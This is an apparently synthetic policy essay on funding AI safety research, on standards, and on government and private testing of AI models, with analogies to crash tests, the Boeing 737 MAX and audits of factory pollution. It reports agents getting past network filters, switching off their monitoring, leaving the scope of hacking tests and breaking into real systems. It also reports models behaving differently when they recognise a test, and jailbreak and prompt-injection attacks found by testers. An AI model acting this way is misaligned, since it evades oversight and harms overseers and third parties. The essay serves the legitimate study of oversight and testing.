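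Research that improves both safety and capability can prevent accidents, since a model that makes fewer mistakes gives bad medical advice less often. But companies will usually pay for this research themselves, so governments have little reason to fund it. It may also bring more dangerous systems sooner. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that commits a fixed share of its computing power to safety before knowing how well safety research will work. Under the rules tested, the company loses little by committing early unless the safety work also advances capability.

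### Would public money add anything?

A government grant might replace money that a company or charity would have spent anyway. Sabrina Howell (2017) tested something similar in *Financing Innovation*, using small companies that applied to the US Department of Energy for research grants. The department ranked the applicants, so Howell could compare those just above the cut-off with similar ones just below it. An early-stage grant raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10% to 19%, so in this case public money attracted private money.

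Unlike those companies, leading AI developers are not short of cash, so a grant to one could well replace money the developer would have spent anyway. Grants to universities and non-profits are less likely to do so. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project paid for proposals that the AI Security Institute had already vetted, which suggests that a public programme can draw in company money, although OpenAI might otherwise have spent that money on other safety work.

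Government funding is more likely to replace private money when philanthropists already support the field. If Coefficient Giving already intends to fund every good project, a government that pays for one only saves Coefficient Giving money. There is still a case for several funders, because one organisation's mistakes about which ideas are promising could otherwise shape the whole field. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, an alignment research organisation, is its largest ever for AI safety. Coefficient Giving will be Resolution's only funder at first, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

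The more serious problem may be a shortage of researchers. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Resolution will get $52 million of its grant only if it hires well enough and needs the computing power. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, used to be chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, so the government lost some of the expertise that the charity gained. In the March newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made a rough estimate that the people working on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

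When researchers are scarce, extra money can end up in their salaries. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay, and that ignoring this could make research policy look 30% to 50% more effective than it was. Higher pay can bring people into the field, but training takes years. A government that expects to need safety researchers in 2030 would have to fund PhD students now, even if there are few good projects for them today.

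Some experiments also need computing power and access to advanced models, which a university can't easily buy with an ordinary grant. AI Forge plans to provide both to university researchers, and the Alignment Project can offer credits for cloud computing and for running commercial models. DARPA says AI Forge projects will cost at most $3 million each, which is too little to train a frontier model from scratch, so their researchers will depend on companies to let them study existing ones.

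In Gan's model, AI companies supply the computing power for safety research themselves, rather than a government buying it. A regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long capability research can be delayed, and the company moves some of its computing power to safety. If the chance of a catastrophe at full speed is 75%, taking computing power from customers early cuts it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Among the rules tested that also take computing power from capability research, the best lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. These percentages depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts, but they suggest that moving computing power inside companies could matter more than small grants to universities.

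AI systems may also relieve the shortage of researchers. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, meaning, as Scripps News explains, that it took those tasks from a general instruction to a finished result while a person mainly reviewed the work. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time. If agents can do good safety research, a university with plenty of computing power could get much more done with the same staff. But the developers have more computing power and get new models first, so public researchers could fall further behind.

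People would also have to check the agents' work, a problem METR already faced when it relied on an AI model in the Hugging Face inquiry. Companies will be tempted to skimp on checking when it slows them down, so independent checking is a good candidate for public funding.

### How could incident reports guide the funding?

Funders often choose topics by asking experts. DARPA and NSF drew up AI Forge's list of 15 research challenges after a workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. Incident reports could add evidence about what goes wrong in practice. The Hugging Face inquiry, for instance, suggests a need for research on logs that an agent can't alter and on training agents to ask for help when a task is impossible.

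CAISSI is in a good position to make this connection because it is meant to receive developers' voluntary reports and also advises on AI Forge's list, which DARPA plans to revise every six months. Suppose that in one six-month period the centre receives 200 reports of agents getting past a network filter and 20 of agents switching off their monitoring. The problem with more reports doesn't necessarily deserve the research money. If developers can fix the filters with a known method, they need a deadline more than a research grant. The 20 reports make a better case for research if nobody knows how to keep an agent from switching off its monitoring.

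A funder that relied only on incident reports would miss some dangers. Hospital staff reported falls far more reliably than harm from catheters, and AI developers will likewise report what their monitoring happens to catch. Reports also can't measure a type of catastrophe that has never happened. A funder could use incident reports to allocate part of its budget and keep the rest for problems that people are unlikely to notice or report.

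## Can standards and government testing catch failures before release?

Even when research produces a better safeguard, someone has to check that a particular product has it and that it works. Arnold and Toner's third recommendation was to build the standards and testing capacity to do this. Government testers have since found serious flaws in AI systems, and developers have fixed some of them. But the testers depend on companies for access, and passing a test is weak evidence that a system is safe.

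### What does a standard contain?

A standard is a written agreement about how to make, describe or check something. The table compares the American safety standard for bicycle helmets with an invented standard for AI agents.

| Part | Bicycle helmet | AI agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | What counts as a bicycle helmet | What counts as leaving a test network |
| Process | The maker tests samples from production and keeps records | The developer tests every new version and keeps the logs |
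| Test method | Drop the helmet, with a model head inside, about 2 metres onto a flat anvil | Give the agent 10,000 set tasks on a network with known weak points |
| Pass mark | The model head's acceleration never exceeds 300 times gravity | The agent leaves the network in no more than one task |

The pass mark is the hardest part of an AI standard to write. Helmet engineers could use research on how hard a blow the head can take. Nobody has similar evidence linking the number of escapes in a test to the amount of harm in use, so the "one task" in the table is a guess.

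Writing an international standard usually takes about three years, and an AI developer may release several generations of models in that time. A committee of experts drafts the standard, national standards bodies comment, and the members vote. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), two thirds of the participating members must approve and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against.

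NIST tries to speed this up with "zero drafts", early versions that it develops with companies and researchers, then hands to the private bodies that write standards. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes a group within NIST's AI consortium that is drafting one on testing. The consortium has about 280 members, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST had not published records of its meetings or accomplishments since the consortium began.

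### Can a well-run company still release a dangerous model?

Many AI standards cover how a company organises its work but include no test of the product. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires a company to write an AI policy, assess risks, make named people responsible, audit itself and fix any problems the audit finds. An outside auditor can then certify the company, mostly by reading documents and interviewing staff.

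Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received this certificate. A year later, one of its models broke into a real organisation's systems during a test, and the company took about seven months to notice. The certificate may still have been correct, because an auditor could approve a company's procedures without checking whether a particular test machine was connected to the internet.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and offers no certification. Organisations that follow it assign responsibility for risks and identify, measure and manage them, but each organisation decides how much risk to accept. The framework's content is also open to political change. According to NIST slides (2026), the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and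 inclusion.

Management standards are still useful because a test only helps if somebody acts on the results. ISO/IEC 42001 makes named people responsible for risks, which addresses the kind of failure that occurred at Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island. But somebody still has to test an agent to find out whether it will forge its logs.

### What did Europe's late standards cost?

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It leaves the details to standards. If a company follows an officially recognised standard, the law presumes that it complies with the requirements that standard covers. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and by October 2025 they were aiming for the end of 2026.

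With the standards unfinished, the EU postponed the duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, these rules don't require a company selling hiring software to show that it has tested the software for bias. Applicants can still sue under discrimination law, but they would first have to find out that the software was at fault.

Companies had reason to complain, because without standards each would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant, and small companies would have struggled most to afford legal advice. But the Act lets companies show compliance in other ways, and some of the postponed duties hardly need a technical standard. An employer doesn't need one, for example, to tell its supplier that a program has rejected every disabled applicant. The EU could have started with those duties and delayed the rest.

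### What became of the National AI Testbed?

The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST launched in July 2026, is the closest thing so far to the testbed that Arnold and Toner proposed.

AITE keeps its test data secret, which helps prevent models from scoring well by reproducing memorised answers. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include the questions and answers of published tests. In AITE, an organisation with suitable data, such as a set of specialised images, gives NIST the data and a task. Developers submit their models, and NIST runs them and publishes the scores with a measure of uncertainty.

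NIST (2026) planned to expand the testbed to hundreds of tests in four phases, but it opened with three tests and results from one model. All three tests involve analysing images, according to NIST's announcement. Taking part is voluntary, and how fast the testbed grows depends on NIST's capacity and how many organisations join.

AITE also measures something different from what Arnold and Toner had in mind. A score for reading images could show that a skin-cancer app fails on dark skin, if the test includes photographs of dark skin, but not that OptiVolt, the power company's program in their story, would wear out its turbines in a heat wave. To find that, testers would need to simulate a power station through several weeks of hot weather.

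### How has the American testing body changed?

CAISSI has changed its name twice in three years.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The Biden administration announces the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic agree to let it test their models |
| June 2025 | The Trump administration renames it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
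| April 2026 | CAISI hires a director and dismisses him within days |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign testing agreements |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI, after an order telling agencies to call AI "super intelligence" |
| October 2026 | The White House plans to take over three of its senior officials |

The director's replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been doing the job as well as his own. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). AISI has said it has more than 100 technical staff. No comparable figure is public for CAISSI, but a CSET analyst told CNN that it has far fewer staff and much less computing power than the companies it tests (Gold,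 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

The Associated Press also found that the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and that Congress had begun asking why in August. On 24 November the centre did ask for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system's help than without it (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). The guide covers how to test and does not report how particular models performed.

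The White House's growing role could help or harm the centre. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that a White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Officials close to the president may find it easier to get money and a hearing, but harder to publish a result that embarrasses an American company the president wants to promote. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The law would protect the centre from the fate of the Cyber Safety Review Board, but the bill will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first.

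### What happens in a British evaluation?

Testers ask two different questions about a dangerous ability. They may ask whether the model has it, or whether the safeguards stop people from using it. AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 concerned safeguards against helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI has described how it went:

1. OpenAI gave AISI access to prototypes of its safeguards before the public had them, along with information about how they worked.
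2. A team of specialists in biosecurity and in attacking AI systems looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the safeguards on a wide range of forbidden questions.
3. The safeguards stayed on for these attacks, because they were what AISI was testing. OpenAI could also switch some of them off so that the team could study the others separately.
4. AISI reported more than a dozen weaknesses.
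5. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI attacked them again.

The cycle began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. AISI was therefore still finding weaknesses after customers had started using one of the products. OpenAI gave no figure for how much harder the safeguards became to beat, and as the company being tested, it had an interest in calling the work a success. Still, the work is good evidence that outsiders can find failures a developer has missed, and that the developer will fix them.

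When the American centre tested ChatGPT Agent, its staff found two security flaws that OpenAI's engineers had at first thought nobody could exploit. The testers combined the flaws with a trick that made the agent follow an attacker's instructions, which let them take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning of them. The testers had early access to the system but found the flaws by attacking the version already on sale.

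To measure the most harmful things a model can do, testers usually want its safeguards off, since a thief who stole the model would remove them. NIST says developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. AISI's 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 measured harmful abilities of this kind with 95 hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). GPT-5.5 was only the second model to complete the whole attack. However, the simulated network had no active defences (The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*), and a real company might have noticed the attack before it was finished.

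### When a developer and a tester disagree

Results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show why it is worth having more than one tester. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within what it is authorised to do. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

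AISI found nearly the opposite, reporting on 28 September 2026 that Astra attacked software suppliers in simulations without being asked more often than earlier OpenAI models did. With OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off, Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web.

Both results can be true, because most of OpenAI's tasks were probably ordinary programming work, while AISI told the model to hack something and watched whether it stopped at the boundary. OpenAI's result is more relevant to a company buying Astra to fix spreadsheets, and AISI's to a government worried about another Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI had been the only tester, officials would have heard only that the new model was better behaved.

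### How much does a clean test prove?

If an agent's chance of trying to escape is *p* per run, the probability that it never tries in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after 3,000 runs without an attempt, testers can be 95% confident only that the agent tries to escape less than about once in 1,000 runs. A company whose agents carry out 10 million tasks a day could still have 10,000 attempts a day. Lowering the limit to one in 10 million would require about 30 million runs without an attempt.

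The formula also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones, and this assumption is less likely to hold. This is why testers such as AISI spend so much time attacking a system instead of sampling its ordinary behaviour. An attack is far more likely to find a rare failure, but it gives no estimate of how often customers will encounter it. If the attackers find nothing, more skilled attackers might still find a failure.

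### When the product recognises the test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that millions of its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls up for the test and down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

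AI models can recognise tests too, even without being programmed to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real conversations. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's awareness of being tested limits what its alignment tests can show.

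A model that recognises a test might behave well only because it is being tested. It might also misbehave because it thinks nothing is real, as Claude did when its instructions wrongly told it that it was in a simulation. Testers can make their tasks more realistic or replay real customers' requests, but the best check may be to keep monitoring the model after release. If an agent never left its permitted scope in testing but does so in one run in 1,000 in use, the developer learns that the agent has this fault and that the tests missed it.

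### Bad questions and easy questions

Tests also contain mistakes. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) checked a sample of questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. It estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions had errors, such as a wrong answer marked as correct, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined. If a regulator had used those virology questions to judge whether a model knew too much about viruses, the score would have partly reflected errors in the test. Faulty questions can also cause harm beyond a distorted score. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on tasks they could not complete in the permitted way.

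Even a perfect test eventually becomes too easy as models improve. AISI measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Two later models beat both trends, and AISI is unsure whether they mark a new, faster one. If the hardest task in a test is 16 times as long as today's models can manage, they are four doublings away from completing it, which would take 32 months at the slower rate and about 19 at the faster one. If an agency took two years to agree on that test, it would be useful for only eight months at the slower rate, and at the faster rate models would outgrow it before it was adopted.

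### Can testing be too dangerous?

AISI's tests caused an incident in July 2026. According to OpenAI, AI agents had to break into three connected simulated networks. AISI had named several systems as out of bounds. It had also switched on live internet access so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. In 19 cases, agents went beyond the scope of the test. Two cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest another developer's models.

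AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests for about two months. It tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them. It resumed most of its testing around the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Tighter controls make tests less realistic, since an agent without internet access may look less capable than it would be if a criminal used it. Testers could restore some realism by copying useful parts of the internet onto a closed network. The extra work is justified because a safety test that harms strangers is hard to defend.

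### Do better crash-test ratings mean fewer deaths?

Cars offer the best evidence about whether test results predict safety in use. The US government began publishing crash-test results in the late 1970s. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a private body funded by insurers, runs its own tests and rates cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

Charles Kahane (1994), a researcher at the US road safety regulator, studied head-on collisions between cars in which both drivers wore seat belts. The driver of a car with a good government score was about 20% to 25% less likely to die than the driver of an equally heavy car with a poor score. Charles Farmer (2005) found a bigger difference for the institute's frontal test. In head-on collisions between a car rated good and a car rated poor, the driver of the car rated good was 74% less likely to die, after allowing for differences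 such as weight and the driver's age.

Teoh and Lund (2011) did the same for side impacts in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*. They compared only cars that already had side airbags protecting the head and torso. When another vehicle hit the driver's side, drivers were less likely to die than those in cars rated poor by:

- 70% in cars rated good;
- 64% in cars rated acceptable;
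- 49% in cars rated marginal.

Good crash-test results seem to identify safer cars, since risk falls steadily as the rating rises and three studies of different tests found similar results. But cars with better side ratings also tended to have lower death rates in other types of crash, so some of the difference may come from generally sturdier cars. The studies also don't prove that the tests caused carmakers to improve their designs, and Farmer, Teoh and Lund all worked for the institute whose tests they were checking.

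Nobody has shown that AI systems with better safety test scores cause less harm after release. Researchers would need to know how models scored, how much people used them and how much harm followed, but only the scores are widely available. Reliable incident reports would supply some of the missing data on harm. If agents that pass an escape test later escape as often as those that fail it, testers should replace the test.

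Another advantage of crash tests is that buyers can see the results, so a carmaker with a poor rating loses sales and has a reason to redesign the car. CAISI mostly gives its findings to the developer and to other officials. A developer may still fix what the testers found, as OpenAI did, but customers can't reward the company that needed the fewest fixes. CAISI has good reason to keep the details of a working jailbreak secret, but it could still publish a grade.

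### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX?

Crash-testers choose the car and run the test themselves, but the FAA lets selected employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the certification work on its behalf. It has long done this because it lacks the staff to check every part of an airliner.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier models, mounted further forward, which could push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS was originally designed to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, but Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees, and the software could act on a reading from a single sensor. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. Boeing had not sent them documents describing it.

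The House transportation committee's September 2020 final report describes a 2012 simulator test of MCAS that should have been treated as a warning. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system switched on by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". The certification rules assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Some Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test and did not tell the agency.

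In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019 the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crashes killed 346 people.

The delegated employees acted on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing paid and promoted them. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over who does this work and made it illegal to interfere with the employees doing it.

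Delegation was only part of the problem, because a government tester that finds a danger must also be willing to ground the product. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

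### Should governments or private auditors do the testing?

The case for government testers is strongest when a test requires secret information. CAISI can run tests in classified settings and consult people who know how real weapons work. House Democrat Josh Gottheimer argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

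But government testers need access to the model, and neither the American nor the British body can require developers to provide it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release but warns that its access depends on goodwill. In September, for example, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. The White House then reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold other new models until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. In October Britain announced that it had regained access, including to Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though the minister cautioned about relying on "someone else's technology", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

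In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Under the executive order behind it, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other partners. A bill from Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler would require developers to give the National Security Agency access before release, for 30 days or at most 60, and generally to carry out its recommendations. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. That clause would stop officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but if the agency had too few testers, models could be released before it finished reviewing them.

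Private auditors can grow faster than a government office, and they don't have to answer to the White House. Their weakness is that the company under audit often chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory hired its own pollution auditor, and the auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

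This experiment is better evidence than the crash tests or the 737 MAX because the researchers assigned the rules at random. Its result also fits both cases. IIHS is private, but it is funded by insurers, who have to pay when people get hurt. Boeing's certifiers did official work, but their careers depended on Boeing. Who pays the tester seems to matter more than whether the tester is a public body.

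Unlike California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits of frontier developers. These audits can check whether a company followed its safety plan, even if the auditor never sees classified material. The Gujarat evidence suggests they will work much better if developers can't pick the most agreeable auditor.

Two California bills from 2025 took different approaches to regulating AI auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over harm. Developers would have had a strong reason to choose the most lenient certifier, and a victim could have lost in court because of a certificate the defendant had paid for. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state and given people a way to report their misconduct. Registration is the safer place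 to start, though it doesn't by itself stop developers from paying their own auditors.

California could adopt the Gujarat rules without creating a large agency. Developers would pay into a fund, the state would assign the auditors, and a small team of officials would repeat a sample of their tests. The state would still have to find auditors who know the technology and don't hope to work for a developer next. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and colleagues, calls for California to strengthen its evaluation capacity, but one of the paper's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Requiring auditors to wait a year before joining a company they have audited would make them more independent, but probably also harder to recruit.
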